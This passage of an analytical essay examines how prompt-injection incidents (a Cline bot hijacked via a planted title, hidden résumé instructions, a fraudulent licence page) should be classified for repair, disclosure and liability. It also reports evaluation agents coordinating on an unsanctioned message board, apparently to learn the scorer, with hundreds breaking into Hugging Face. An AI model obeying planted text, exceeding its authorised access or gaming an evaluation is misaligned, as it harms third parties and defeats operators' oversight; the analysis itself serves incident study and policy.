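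The model-fault view explains the Grok case less well. A good assistant should be able to decode Morse code for a user. A better model might have detected the danger in tagging Bankrbot, but only if it had information that another company's software would treat its public reply as an order to pay.

### Repair, disclosure and payment

Both views can be right about the same event. Atherton and McGregor distinguish misuse, failure and security cases but say that these categories can overlap and that responsibility may be shared among developers, deployers, operators, institutions and users. Their account fits the confirmed attacks better than either view alone. Removing either Claude's compliance or the shell access would have closed the attacker's route into Cline.

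A stronger form of the argument is that the label still matters in practice because it decides who must repair the system, disclose the event and pay for the damage. This is largely true of repair. If a bug-bounty team classifies a report as a content problem, the researcher earns nothing and a different team handles it. Cline was able to remove its bot within 30 minutes because it treated the case as a security flaw, whereas treating it as a model fault would have meant waiting for Anthropic to train a more resistant Claude.

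The label has less effect on whether a company must report an incident. The EU AI Act's definition covers an incident "or malfunctioning", so a provider gains nothing by choosing one word over the other. The GDPR's reporting duty applies only to a breach of security, but claiming that a model merely malfunctioned would be a weak defence. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental disclosure, and regulators already treat an email sent to the wrong person as a breach. Meta notified US states of the Instagram takeovers while maintaining that its AI tool had "functioned as intended".

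Who pays for an incident often depends on contracts, and their wording may matter a great deal. For example, a recruitment agency's contract might make its software supplier responsible for defects but not for attacks by third parties. If an injected line then makes the tool leak a client's data, the agency will call it a defect and the supplier will call it an attack. An insurer that covers only one of the two will also take a position on which it was.

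Under EU law, whether an incident counts as a security failure or a malfunction matters less for some victims. A new directive on product liability, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, a manufacturer is no less liable for a defect because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. But it compensates individuals only for death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, so an applicant who missed an interview because a rival cheated would get nothing.

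### Would it have happened without the text?

A simpler test, which avoids the word "malfunction", is whether the system would have done the same thing without the outsider's text. The AI Incident Database uses a different test, based on what would have happened without the AI system. Both tests can identify a cause of the same event. For example, the attacker needed both the bot and the planted title to get into Cline.

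The flan email is easy to classify because, if a model wrote it, the model almost certainly would not have included a recipe without the line in Mattis's profile. The same is true of the ICML reviews, since a reviewer was very unlikely to use both assigned phrases by chance.

Finding out whether planted text caused a less unusual output requires an experiment. An operator with logs could run the same prompt many times with and without the text, as Baxi and colleagues did with invented résumés. Because the model's rankings vary from run to run, this would give only a probability that the text affected any single candidate's result. Nobody outside the employers has the records needed to run this experiment for the job seeker who got three interviews.

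Hidden false qualifications show that the test is too broad. A screener that gives a candidate a high score because of an invented certificate in hidden white text would not have done so without that text. But the same is true of an invented certificate in visible black text, and of a real one. Every résumé is text that an outsider writes to influence the reader's decision.

These cases also differ in whether a careful person reading the same text would have done the same thing. A recruiter might well have believed the invented certificate, so the employer needs to check qualifications. But no careful recruiter would give a candidate full marks because of an instruction in the résumé, and checking certificates won't stop a model from doing so.

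Zscaler's $3 licence page falls between the two. The agent would not have paid without the page, but a hurried programmer might have paid too. This is better described as fraud against an agent than as disobedience, although the hidden instructions made the fraud more effective. The two questions don't settle who should cover the loss, but they show whether to fix the model's handling of instructions or its checking of facts first.

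### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

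On the published account, AI agents attacked Hugging Face without their operator's authorisation, but no outsider had to plant text to trick them into it, so the case isn't a prompt injection. Filtering web pages and emails for hidden commands would not have removed the cause that METR describes. OpenAI needed better isolation and agents that stayed within the limits of the test.

Hugging Face still suffered a security breach, because someone else's software entered its systems without permission. It had to respond the same way whether a criminal or a scoring system was behind the attack. For OpenAI, the same event was a failure to control its own agents. Anyone recording the event in a database that allows only one main cause would have to choose between these descriptions.

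Classification can be awkward under California's law. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and METR's findings concern a computer break-in. Deceiving the developer to avoid its controls can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether an unsanctioned message board inside a cybersecurity evaluation meets those conditions.

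The message board also complicates the test. No outsider planted text, but the agents read one another's messages, and some of the 700 may have joined the attack on Hugging Face only because of what they read. The mechanism could then resemble prompt injection, even though the text came from inside OpenAI's evaluation. A defence that screens only text from outsiders would not have blocked these messages.
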